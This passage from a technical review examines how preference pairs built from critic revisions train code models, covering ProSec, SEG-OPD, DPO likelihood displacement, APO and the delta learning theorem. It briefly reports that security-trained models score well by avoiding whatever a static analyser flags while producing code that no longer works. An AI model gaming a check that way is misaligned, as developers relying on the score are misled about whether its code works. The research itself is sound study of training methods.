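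Zhou and colleagues report that the average of seven benchmark scores rose from 46.6 to 49.0 for a model based on DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and from 52.2 to 55.2 for one based on Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, which used only 20,000 of the instructions. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, trained on millions of examples, also averages 55.2. About two thirds of the Qwen-based model's gain came from two versions of MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python exercises. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, rose from 18.2 to 19.1. Leaving out the critique conversations lowered performance more than leaving out the model's own winning answers, though the conversations contain GPT-4o's code as well as the critic's comments.

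Zhou and colleagues checked their scoring system, giving a rare estimate of how often a judge ranks code the wrong way round. They drew ten answers to each of the 164 problems in HumanEval+, a benchmark with extensive tests, and compared the highest-scored answer with the lowest-scored. The highest-scored answer failed and the lowest-scored passed in 4.3% of problems for the DeepSeek-based model and 3.0% for the Qwen-based one, which they call a low error rate. But in most problems both answers passed or both failed. Their figures imply that exactly one passed in about 40 problems for the first model and 21 for the second, and that the scoring had the order wrong in 7 and 5 of these. That is roughly one in five, even though the answers compared had the widest gap in score.

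Zhou and colleagues also tried turning the highest- and lowest-scored answers into preference pairs. DPO cut the fine-tuned Qwen model's HumanEval+ score from 78.0 to 50.0. ORPO, which combines the comparison with imitation of the chosen answer, raised it to 79.3. Both methods used the same pairs, so wrong labels alone can't explain the drop under DPO. They attribute it to DPO's tendency to make correct code less likely during training.

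In *CodeEvo*, Sun, Gong and colleagues (2025) also trained by imitation, but they included revised programs in the training data. One model writes a program and some tests for it, and a reviewer reads the program and test results, then gives feedback. The first model can revise up to three times. Only the final program is used for fine-tuning, and only if the reviewer is satisfied with it. Qwen3-8B improved more from about 17,000 of the harder examples, made this way by two 32B models, than from 75,000 examples made with OSS-Instruct, an older method without review. The released data includes the rejected drafts, so other developers could use it to build preference pairs with test results attached.

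### ProSec and security training

ProSec does train on pairs of drafts and revisions. Its critic is a static analyser, like those that supplied CodePrefBench's security answers.

Xu and colleagues found that only about 0.7% of the tasks in a standard instruction set brought out such weaknesses, so they had Claude 3.5 Haiku write new tasks that combined ordinary programming tasks with situations from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws. The model being trained answers these new tasks. When the analyser flags an answer, the same model is given its code and the analyser's report and writes a repair. If the analyser flags nothing in the repair, the repair becomes the chosen answer and the original code becomes the rejected one.

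Xu and colleagues argue against the simpler method of sampling several answers and choosing one that the analyser doesn't flag. Their example is a program that lists the files in a directory. The vulnerable version passes the user's text directly to the operating system, so an attacker can add a command that deletes everything. Another sample might avoid being flagged only because it lists one fixed directory and takes no input. That sample is harmless, but it doesn't show the model how to handle input safely, as a repair of the vulnerable version would because it has to keep the risky feature.

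If a repair adds a clean-up function that appears only in chosen answers, the model may start to use that function everywhere, including in programs that only print text. Xu and colleagues counter this with a second set of pairs, in which the instruction is an ordinary one, the chosen answer is the model's normal response, and the rejected answer is the repair. When they included only a tenth of this set, the share of vulnerable code fell to about 6%, but the model's score on general programming tasks fell to about 15%, from roughly 43% before training. With seven tenths of the set, 26% of the code was vulnerable and the score was 45%.

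In the main experiments, Xu and colleagues trained with SimPO, a relative of DPO that averages log-probabilities over the length of the answer and needs no reference model. The share of answers with vulnerable code fell from 50.6% to 33.5% for Phi-3 mini and from 52.0% to 26.0% for CodeLlama 7B. General coding scores rose by 2 to 5 points on two multilingual benchmarks. DPO improved security less than SimPO did, but Xu and colleagues tuned only SimPO extensively. Without this training, Phi-3 mini needed up to five rounds of analysis and repair per request to reach a similar level of security.

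The security benchmark also relies on static analysis, so a model can score well by avoiding whatever the analyser flags, even if its code doesn't work. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* when they compared ProSec with their own method. The table shows scores in percent before and after ProSec training.

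| Model | Safe, CyberSecEval | Working, CyberSecEval | Safe, CWEval | Working, CWEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 64.5 → 77.0 | 36.3 → 13.9 | 23.5 → 16.0 | 42.5 → 27.4 | 26.0 → 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 62.4 → 71.7 | 45.6 → 22.7 | 32.8 → 14.6 | 59.1 → 24.4 | 75.0 → 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 61.5 → 69.3 | 54.3 → 25.7 | 33.6 → 27.4 | 60.2 → 48.6 | 79.9 → 59.5 |

On CyberSecEval, which comes from the same Meta project as the benchmark Xu and colleagues used, more of the code was safe but less than half as much of it worked. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether the code did what the task asked. On CWEval, which uses unit tests instead, both working code and safety declined. Wu and colleagues have an interest in the outcome and trained the 7B Qwen version themselves, but working code declined for every model on both security benchmarks.

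The two teams agree about CodeLlama's general coding, since its score on HumanEval+ didn't change. But when the model had ten attempts at each problem, the share it solved at least once fell from 57.3% to 34.8%, which suggests its answers became less varied. The teams disagree about the 3B Qwen model, which improved on general coding in Xu and colleagues' tests. It scored only 10.6% on Python in those tests before training, whereas Wu and colleagues measured 75.0% on a stricter version of the same exercises. The low score probably reflects a problem with answer formatting, so the improvement is hard to interpret.

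A likely cause of the broken code is that ProSec never runs the repairs. A repair that removes the feature along with the vulnerability still passes the analyser, and the loss rewards it as much as a good repair. The second set of pairs protects performance on ordinary tasks, but no pair rewards working code on security-sensitive tasks.

Keeping the repair close to the draft may help. Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded code for resembling the original model's answer in syntactic structure. Without that reward, safety rose by 2.0 points, but the score for working code fell by 5.6. Localized Preference Optimization, which *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* describes, instead changes the loss to train only on the tokens that differ between the secure and insecure versions. It cut security issues by 19% to 40% and also improved general code quality.

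### Rewriting one sentence of the reasoning

SEG-OPD revises the reasoning that precedes a program. It extends on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes a solution and is trained to match a stronger teacher's probabilities for each token. But if the student starts with a wrong approach, the teacher's probabilities only indicate how to continue from there, and the training never shows what the student should have written instead.

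Zhang and colleagues supply that missing alternative. They take a failed solution and find a point where the student was most uncertain about its next token. The sentence containing that point becomes the rejected text. Given the problem, the reasoning so far and the student's sentence, the teacher writes a replacement that continues to a full solution. If that solution passes a correctness check, its first sentence becomes the chosen text. They train the student on the two sentences with a length-adjusted DPO loss, and on the rest of the solution with ordinary distillation.

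Each teacher is a model of the same family and size as its student that has had additional reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of programming problems solved after plain distillation and after SEG-OPD.

| Student | Codeforces | TACO | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 33.3 → 36.3 | 28.3 → 31.3 | 73.3 → 81.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 42.3 → 45.9 | 43.3 → 43.7 | 82.3 → 85.9 |
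| Qwen3 8B | 46.4 → 48.9 | 45.1 → 45.4 | 76.6 → 82.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 37.4 → 41.6 | 45.1 → 47.7 | 81.1 → 83.4 |

SEG-OPD did better in all twelve comparisons, by about 3 points on average. It also beat the best of three more elaborate distillation methods in ten of the twelve. The Codeforces set has only 123 problems, so a single difference of 2 or 3 points there means little, but improvement in all twelve comparisons is unlikely to be luck.

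One published example shows what the student learned. The task is to rearrange a string using a stack, a list that returns its most recently added item first, so that the result comes as early as possible in alphabetical order. Before training, the student wrote a program that used only the next input letter to decide when to take a letter off the stack, and the program failed. After training, the student started with the same rule, tried it on the sample input "acdb", identified the result as wrong, and switched to comparing with the smallest letter still to come, which produced a program that passed every test.

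Zhang and colleagues also audited a sample of 1,024 pairs by asking GPT-5.6 Sol which sentence was more correct and made more progress, without telling it who had written which. For code, it preferred the teacher's sentence in 89.7% of pairs with the 4B student and 88.4% with the 8B student. It preferred the student's in 6.4% and 5.9%, and the rest were ties. For mathematics, it preferred the teacher's sentence in 86.9% and 87.3% of pairs. If the evaluator is right, about 6% of the code pairs are inverted. That rate is low, but the pairs had already passed a correctness check, which Critic-Evol doesn't have, and the rate is based on a model's opinion of single sentences.

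The most informative results come from versions of the method with one part changed. All of them use the 4B student.

| Version | Codeforces | TACO | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SEG-OPD | 45.9 | 43.7 | 85.9 |
| Sentence chosen at random | 42.6 | 38.1 | 72.5 |
| Teacher continues without seeing the student's sentence | 40.3 | 33.3 | 71.9 |
| Student imitates the teacher's sentence, with no comparison | 37.6 | 31.8 | 70.7 |
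| Plain distillation | 42.3 | 43.3 | 82.3 |

The student scored 6 to 14 points higher when the teacher was given the sentence it was replacing than when the teacher continued from the same place without it. The teacher writes about the same amount in both versions, so this is close to an equal-compute comparison of revised and independent answers. Training the student on preference pairs also worked much better than training it to imitate the same revisions.

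The size of these gaps calls for some caution, because adding useful sentences to plain distillation shouldn't lower its HumanEval+ score by 10 points, as it did with these variants. The training appears fragile. In one setting, revising two sentences per solution instead of one brought accuracy down from a peak of 45.8% to 32.7% by the end of training. Zhang and colleagues chose a separate weight for the pair loss for each student and subject, but they don't describe doing the same for the variants. Some of the difference may therefore come from settings that suited the full method best.

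### Pairs without a revision

Two other systems trained code generators on pairs without revising anything. *CodeLutra* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's successful attempts with its failed ones and repeated the process as the model improved. With 500 training samples, Llama 3 8B went from 28.2% to 48.6% on a difficult data science task, close to GPT-4's level. This gain is far larger than any in the SEG-OPD or RefineCoder reports, but it comes from one specialised task on which the model started low. The method also needs known correct answers, as Zhou and colleagues point out, whereas a critic is most useful when those are unavailable.

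JetBrains, which makes programming editors, used preference pairs mainly to improve style. *Mellum* (Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues, 2025) describes a 4B model that completes code as a developer types. After fine-tuning, the model still wrote long, hard-to-read completions and sometimes left a function as an empty placeholder. The team sampled several completions at each point, had an LLM judge score them for readability and usefulness, and trained the model on the results with DPO.

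The multilingual model's share of completions identical to the original code rose from 30.4% to 42.7% on JetBrains' own benchmark. Its scores fell slightly on two public benchmarks that run the code, from 52.9 to 52.2 and from 55.9 to 53.8. Pavlichenko and colleagues note that the public tests differ from real use in an editor, where stopping at the right point matters a great deal. The result fits the concern raised by the `get_all_words` record, because training on pairs chosen for readability changed how the model wrote without making its code more likely to work.

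### What the comparisons leave out

Most of these projects changed several things at once. RefineCoder added the model's own answers, a judge to select them and a critic to comment on them. ProSec introduced new tasks, repairs and a second set of reversed pairs. Mellum's preference stage also cut long completions into shorter ones. A higher final score shows that the combination worked, but not how much the revisions contributed.

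ProSec includes one comparison with pairs from another source, SafeCoder, an earlier dataset of vulnerabilities that programmers had fixed in real projects. Xu and colleagues trained Phi-3 mini on SafeCoder's pairs and, separately, on an equally large random sample of their own. The share of vulnerable code fell from 40.8% to 33.1% with the human fixes and to 28.9% with the model's repairs. However, the tasks also differed, because ProSec's came from a procedure designed to provoke the weaknesses that the benchmark tests for.

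Methods that produce the same number of pairs can also take different amounts of computing time. Ranking six answers in RefineCoder takes 15 comparisons per instruction, or 1.2 million per round for the full dataset. A developer could use the same computing time to generate more samples and sort them with tests, but Zhou and colleagues don't report how well that would work. SEG-OPD took 1.7 to 1.9 times as long to train as plain distillation in the mathematics runs. Extra computing time probably doesn't fully explain SEG-OPD's results, because OmniOPD, a rival method, took more than three times as long as plain distillation and usually scored lower than SEG-OPD. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues held more of these factors constant when they compared revised pairs with other kinds, but they trained a general chat model, not a code generator.

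## What the training loss does with revised pairs

Zhou and colleagues trained their model on the same pairs with DPO and with ORPO. DPO badly damaged the model while ORPO did not, so some of the harm must have come from the training loss. Revised pairs are a special case because a draft and its revision often share most of their text.

### The gradient on a draft and its revision

The DPO loss for one pair is $-\log \sigma(m)$, where $m = \beta(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)$ is the margin. Its derivative with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model's probabilities are constants, so the chain rule gives

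$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction, so the two answers get pushes of equal weight.

The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens. Suppose that the revision consists of an opening $p$, an edited part $a$ and an ending $s$, and that the draft has $b$ in place of $a$. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment with Fill-In-the-Middle for Enhancing Code Generation*, separate the comparison accordingly. The opening contributes the same amount to both answers and drops out, which leaves

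$$\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid x,p) - \log \pi_\theta(b \mid x,p)\big] + \big[\log \pi_\theta(s \mid x,p,a) - \log \pi_\theta(s \mid x,p,b)\big]$$

Their example is a 17-line program that computes an area from two numbers and checks whether it is prime. The right and wrong versions differ only in line 16. If the wrong version were a draft and the right one its revision, DPO would treat the parts as follows:

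| Part | Code | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shared opening | Lines 1 to 15, then `area = x *` | None, because the two terms cancel |
| Edit | `x - y * y` in the revision, `y - (x - y) * (x - y)` in the draft | Raises the first and lowers the second |
| Shared ending | `return "YES" if not is_prime(area) else "NO"` | Raises it after the right formula and lowers it after the wrong one |

The opening's terms cancel in the DPO loss because a language model writes from left to right, so the probability of a token depends only on what comes before it. The ending comes after different code in each program, so its terms don't cancel. DPO therefore penalises the last line of the draft, although that line is correct.

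Ren and colleagues tested this by training a 1.5B model on pairs that differed in one block of code. When they added the shared ending to the loss, the model's LiveCodeBench score fell from 10.8 to 8.2. Adding the opening as well made almost no difference, as expected from the algebra. Including the ending did little harm on easier benchmarks, and the HumanEval score rose from 75.6 to 77.4. It is therefore plausible that shared endings harm training, but this is not well established.

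The position of an edit matters as much as its size. The square-root example in the Critic-Evol prompt was missing only an import. If the critic adds that import on the first line, the whole function comes after the edit, so none of it cancels exactly in the loss. Renaming a variable near the top has a similar effect.

### When both answers become less likely

DPO rewards a growing gap between the two answers, and the gap can grow while both become less likely. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, calculated the effect of one small training step. With $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities,

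$$\text{change in } \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx C\,(\lVert g_w \rVert^2 - g_w \cdot g_l)$$

$$\text{change in } \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx C\,(g_w \cdot g_l - \lVert g_l \rVert^2)$$

where $C$ is the learning rate times $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. The product $g_w \cdot g_l$ measures how much a change that favours one answer also favours the other. Suppose that $\lVert g_w \rVert^2$ is 4, $\lVert g_l \rVert^2$ is 9 and $g_w \cdot g_l$ is 5. The chosen answer then falls by 1 unit and the rejected one by 4. The gap has grown by 3, so the loss has improved.

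Answers that share much of their text tend to have similar gradients, which makes the inner product of their gradients large. Yuan and colleagues also found that the rejected answer often has the larger gradient, and in that case training lowers the probability of both answers.

They then worked out that when two answers differ in one token in the middle, training leaves the probability of the opening unchanged, makes the chosen token more likely, and makes the tokens after it less likely. This result assumes that the shared ending is more probable after the chosen token than after the rejected one. Training then pushes the ending up in the chosen answer less than it pushes it down in the rejected answer, because a token that is already likely has less room to rise. The result also assumes that each push carries over to the ending of the other answer.

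Suppose the model gives the new token a probability of 0.2 and the old one 0.6. One step raises the new token's log-probability by $1 - 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.4$ units. If a later token has a probability of 0.7 after the revision and 0.4 after the draft, with one competing alternative, its log-probability falls by 0.18. Eight such tokens lose 1.44 in total, which is more than the new token gains. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.95 instead, the fall is only 0.0008 per token. Much of the code after a small edit is that predictable, so a long ending isn't necessarily harmful. If the generator wrote the draft itself, it may assign the ending a higher probability after the draft than after the revision, which would reverse the effect.

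In a small experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 to label the sentiment of tweets. Training made the chosen answer more likely only when it was a single word, such as "Positive". The chosen answer became less likely when both answers ended in "sentiment", and its probability fell further when they ended in "sentiment based on my judgement".

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this fall in the probability of chosen answers "likelihood displacement". They consider it benign if the lost probability goes to equally good answers and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. In one test, they trained Llama 3 8B on a single prompt to prefer "Sure" to "Yes". The probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39 at its lowest, averaged over ten prompts, and "No" and "Never" were among the words that became more likely. In a more realistic test, they trained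 the model to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Both answers were refusals in most of the training pairs, so training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another.

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that displacement can easily do harm in mathematics and reasoning, because only a few answers are correct. The same should apply to code, since most small changes that affect what a working program does will break it. Displacement would be harmless if the probability went to the same program with different variable names.

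Researchers disagree about how much small edits are to blame. Pal and colleagues, who introduced DPO-Positive in 2024, linked displacement to pairs with a small edit distance, meaning that few changes turn one answer into the other. Razin and colleagues sorted chat pairs by edit distance and found that it did not predict displacement. A measure based on the model's internal representations did:

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

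$H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's hidden vectors over the tokens of each answer. The formula has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition, with hidden vectors in place of gradients. Pairs with higher scores produced more displacement in every model tested. However, two answers to a chat prompt are rarely as similar as a draft and its revision, so these results are weak evidence about very small edits to code.

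In high-scoring pairs, the rejected answer was often longer than the chosen one. When a critic's feedback is to shorten the answer, the revision creates such a pair, which gives developers another reason to treat rewrites for brevity separately from bug fixes.

Razin and colleagues recommend pairs with clearly distinct answers, whereas D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue for small edits. Small edits make the contrast clearer, but they may also make training less stable.

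Later work suggests that similar text is only part of the cause. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that the DPO loss also follows from a training problem that penalises drift only on answers in the dataset. If some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the best solution to that problem cuts the probability of every answer in the dataset to at most $1/e$, or 37%, of its original value. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) attributes the fall to a squeezing effect, in which the downward push on rejected answers lowers the probability of both chosen and rejected answers and makes models more repetitive. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also reports the fall on test pairs.

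### Keeping the revision likely

DPO-Positive adds a penalty whenever the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025), in *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, who used it to train a Polish language model, give a loss that in this section's symbols is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l) - \lambda \max(0, -\Delta_w)\big)$$

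They set $\beta$ to 0.05 and $\lambda$ to 2.5. Suppose the chosen answer's log-probability has fallen by 1 and the rejected answer's by 6. Under ordinary DPO this counts as progress, with a margin of $0.05 \times 5 = 0.25$ and a loss of 0.58. DPO-Positive subtracts 2.5 from the margin, which raises the loss to 2.35. The rejected answer's log-probability would have to fall by another 50 to offset the penalty. If the chosen answer has become more likely, the penalty is zero and the loss is the same as in DPO.

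In Yuan and colleagues' experiments with Mistral 7B on summaries of Reddit posts, DPO lowered the probability of both answers, while DPO-Positive raised the probability of the chosen answer. An SFT term, which rewards imitation of the chosen answer throughout training, has a similar purpose. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that the drop was largely absent with an SFT term, but the study had no run without one for comparison. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues found that an SFT term prevented the drop, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores raised refusal rates further.

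The drawback of both remedies for revised pairs is that they protect the whole revision, including any mistakes the critic made and any stylistic habits it added. The generator therefore imitates the critic more closely than it would under plain DPO.

Pipano and colleagues instead replace the fixed $\beta$ with a separate one for each answer, which doubles when the answer's probability halves. Their loss, SquaredPO, reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO, but they tested it on summaries and chat, where displacement is often harmless.

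Several groups working on code have tried removing the text that both programs share from the comparison. *Focused-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives double weight to the middle section, where the programs differ, and leaves the rejected program's ending out of the loss. In one of its examples, 90% of the programs continued from a correct middle worked, compared with 3% of those continued from an incorrect one.

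Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IterPref*, worked with data much like a critic's revisions, except that they had tests. A model wrote a program and its tests, then revised the program up to five times until it passed. The passing version became the chosen answer and an earlier version the rejected one. Their loss counts every token of the chosen program but only the changed lines of the rejected one. On an average of nine benchmark scores, it compared with other methods as follows:

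| Model | Before training | DPO | DPO with an SFT term | IterPref's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 45.5 | 45.5 | 43.6 | 48.8 |
| CodeQwen1.5 7B | 49.3 | 47.0 | 46.0 | 52.5 |

This loss counts the shared lines only in the chosen program, so the terms for the shared opening no longer cancel and the model partly imitates the revision. Imitation alone probably does not explain the gains, since adding an SFT term to DPO made the results worse. Masking the shared lines of the draft seems to help independently of imitation.

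Masking can't separate a bug fix from a stylistic change on the same line. *SkelDPO* (2026) narrows the comparison further, to the fragments that determine a program's speed, but it relies on tests and repeated timing to label its programs. Dropping the rejected answer altogether would avoid displacement, but it might also hurt generalisation. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that lowering the rejected answer's probability may help DPO generalise better than imitation does.

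### Anchored preference optimization

Whether a revision should become more likely depends on how good it is compared with what the generator already writes. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which chosen answers score 8 out of 10 and rejected ones 6. A model that usually scores 9 could get worse by learning to write the chosen answers. Their anchored preference optimization (APO) is a family of losses that specify which way each probability should move. With $r_w = \beta\Delta_w$ and $r_l = \beta\Delta_l$, the two main versions are

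$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

APO-zero pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected one down. APO-down pushes both down, the rejected one further.

Displacement can still happen under APO-zero. At the start of training $r_w$ and $r_l$ are both zero, so its first step points in the same direction as DPO's. DPO always gives equal weight to pushing the chosen answer up and pushing the rejected answer down, while APO-zero weights each push by $\sigma(r)(1-\sigma(r))$, which is largest when $r$ is zero. If both answers have fallen, with $r_w$ at −1 and $r_l$ at −3, the weights are 0.197 and 0.045. The upward push is then more than four times as strong as the downward push, which should help the chosen answer recover.

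APO-zero should suit pairs in which a strong critic revises a weaker generator's work, and it outperformed APO-down on revised pairs in D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' experiments. APO-down makes more sense when the model being trained is better than the critic. For example, a developer might train a much stronger model today on revisions that Llama 3 70B wrote in 2024. That model could still learn from the comparison between draft and revision, even though the revision is no longer worth copying.

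Average quality is an incomplete guide to choosing between APO-zero and APO-down for code. A generator that is better than the critic overall will still fail some tasks that the critic solved, and APO-down would make those correct revisions less likely too. Developers with tests could choose the loss for each pair, using APO-zero where the revision passes and the generator usually fails.

DPO can move the generator towards the critic's revisions or away from them, and the direction can depend on how long the developer trains. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tracked held-out pairs during training and found that DPO behaved like APO-zero in the early steps and like APO-down afterwards.

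### What inverted pairs do

None of these losses can detect when a critic's revision breaks a working program. The effect of these inverted pairs depends on whether they follow a pattern.

Take a group of pairs that look alike to the model, so that it gives the chosen answer the same margin $m$ over the rejected one in terms of true quality. If a share $e$ of the labels is inverted, the average DPO loss is

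$$-(1-e)\log \sigma(m) - e \log \sigma(-m)$$

The derivative is zero where $\sigma(m) = 1 - e$, so the best-fitting margin is $\log\frac{1-e}{e}$. This agrees with the more general finding in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) that DPO raises an answer's probability when the answer wins more often than the model implies. At the start of training, where $m$ is zero, the average push towards the better answer is $1-2e$ times as strong as with perfect labels.

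| Inverted pairs | Best-fitting margin | Initial push compared with perfect labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No upper limit | 100% |
| 10% | 2.20 | 80% |
| 20% | 1.39 | 60% |
| 30% | 0.85 | 40% |
| 50% | 0 | 0% |

Random errors therefore weaken the learned preference without reversing it, as long as they affect fewer than half of the pairs. Even a margin of 0.85 is considerable, because with $\beta$ at 0.1 it means that the log-probabilities of the two answers have moved 8.5 apart. The calculation describes what a model learns about the whole group, but a large model that goes through the same data many times can also memorise individual wrong labels.

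Errors tied to a recognisable feature are worse than random ones. Suppose a dataset has 800 bug fixes, of which 5% are inverted, and 200 rewrites that replace a loop with a library call, of which 70% are inverted because the critic tends to overlook a special case. Overall, 18% of the pairs are inverted. If those errors were random, the model would learn a margin of 1.52 in favour of the better program throughout. Because the model can distinguish the two groups, it instead learns a margin of 2.94 for bug fixes and −0.85 for the rewrites, so it prefers the library call even though the loop is usually the better program.

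Collecting more pairs reduces the effect of random errors but reinforces systematic ones. The overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to how much harm the errors do, and a developer who checks a sample of pairs should also count errors by criterion and by type of edit.

### The delta learning theorem

In the calculation above, the critic only had to be right more often than wrong. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result, that a model can learn from the difference between two teachers that are both worse than it is.

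The proof concerns logistic regression, a simple method for sorting inputs into two classes. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and its true class is the sign of $\theta^* \cdot x$, where $\theta^*$ is a fixed vector. The student and the two teachers are also vectors, and each is more accurate the closer its direction is to that of $\theta^*$. The better teacher's label is always the chosen answer and the worse teacher's label is always the rejected one, even when the worse teacher is right.

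The student learns only from examples on which the teachers disagree, because their labels cancel when they agree. Training on these examples moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. On average, the student moves along $v = \theta_c - \theta_r$, where $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the better and worse teachers' vectors, each scaled to length one. The better teacher's vector is closer to the true vector $\theta^*$, so $v$ has a component in the direction of $\theta^*$ however weak both teachers are.

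Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles that the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher make with $\theta^*$. The theorem requires that

$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,(u_0 \cdot u_v) > 0$$

where $u_0$ and $u_v$ are the parts of the student's scaled vector and of $v$ that are perpendicular to $\theta^*$, in other words their errors. The first term is the useful signal from the gap between the teachers. The second is large when the gap also points towards the student's existing mistakes. If $\kappa$ is positive, the number of dimensions is large enough, and the batch size, learning rate and number of steps are suitable, the student becomes more accurate with high probability. Training for too long can undo the gain.

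Geng and colleagues also show that most pairs of teachers meet the condition if their errors point in random directions, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. In their example, the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs improve the student. The useful signal in this case is about 0.096, while the second term is typically about 0.013.

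A critic's errors are unlikely to be random in this sense, so their effect probably depends on which model the generator resembles. If the critic and the generator share mistakes, perhaps because they come from the same family, the second term in the formula grows and may cancel the benefit. If the generator shares mistakes with the draft model, or wrote the drafts itself, the second term can become negative and add to the benefit, because training moves the generator away from its own errors. On this reasoning, the best arrangement would be for the generator to write the drafts and a critic from an unrelated family to revise them. However, this conclusion is extrapolated from a linear model, and no experiment has isolated the effect.

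The theorem also doesn't cover displacement, the problem that makes DPO risky for code. It allows only two possible labels, so lowering the probability of one always raises that of the other, and displacement can't occur. A language model that lowers the probability of a faulty draft can shift that probability to many other programs, many of them also faulty. The theorem also has a single true direction, whereas a revision may improve a program's style and damage its correctness at the same time. Geng and colleagues caution that tuning a language model is more complex than their setting. In their experiments, widening the gap between the teachers stopped helping beyond a certain point, which the theorem does not predict.

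## Revised pairs compared with other pairs

The theorem explains why a gap between two teachers can be enough, but a developer still has to decide how to create it. A strong model can revise a weak model's answers, choose between them, or ignore them and write its own. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared these approaches in 2024 by training the same model on each of four sets of pairs. They call the revision method CLAIR, for Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions.

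### Four datasets from the same prompts

The prompts were 32,000 general requests from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Llama 3 8B Instruct, the model being trained, wrote the drafts, and GPT-4 Turbo was the critic. GPT-4 Turbo was told to act as a teacher and "minimally improve a student's answer", making it clearer, more correct and more engaging, and to copy everything that needed no correction. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues discarded revisions that changed the length too much, which usually happened because GPT-4 Turbo had misunderstood the task. About 29,000 pairs remained.

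The other three datasets use the same prompts but take their answers from different sources. Token overlap is the share of a pair's distinct tokens that occur in both answers, and edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one answer into the other.

| Dataset | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Token overlap | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revisions | GPT-4 Turbo's revision of Llama's draft | Llama's draft | 43.1% | 1,108 |
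| Own samples, judged | The better of two answers by Llama | The other one | 39.1% | 1,258 |
| Other models' answers, judged | The better of two answers by other models | The other one | 18.1% | 1,203 |
| Fresh strong answers | GPT-4 Turbo's own answer | Llama's draft | 24.4% | 1,607 |

Revisions gave the most similar pairs on both measures, but pairs of independent Llama answers were nearly as similar. The average revision changed more than a thousand characters, so the experiment provides little evidence about pairs of programs that differ in one line.

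### Scores with each kind of pair

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama for 18 passes through each dataset and tested it after every pass. Their main benchmark, MixEval-Hard, has difficult questions with known answers, and they used two versions with different questions. On the June 2024 version, Llama scored 41.45% before training and GPT-4 Turbo scored 17 points higher. The table gives the change in points for the best of the 18 checkpoints and for their mean.

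| Pairs | Training | June, best | June, mean | August, best | August, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revisions | APO-zero | 7.65 | 2.93 | 5.95 | 4.39 |
| Revisions | DPO | 0.55 | −1.68 | 5.05 | 2.77 |
| Own samples, judged | APO-zero | 4.65 | 0.02 | 5.35 | 2.19 |
| Own samples, judged | APO-down | 3.65 | 1.60 | 4.25 | 3.06 |
| Own samples, judged | DPO | 4.00 | 0.56 | 5.20 | 2.71 |
| Other models' answers, judged | APO-down | 2.70 | 0.64 | 4.80 | 3.52 |
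| Other models' answers, judged | DPO | 1.10 | −0.74 | 4.30 | 2.85 |
| Fresh strong answers | APO-zero | −1.70 | −2.72 | −4.85 | −12.02 |
| Fresh strong answers | DPO | −5.00 | −6.94 | −3.10 | −4.40 |
| Fresh strong answers | SFT | 2.45 | 0.49 | 5.05 | 2.73 |

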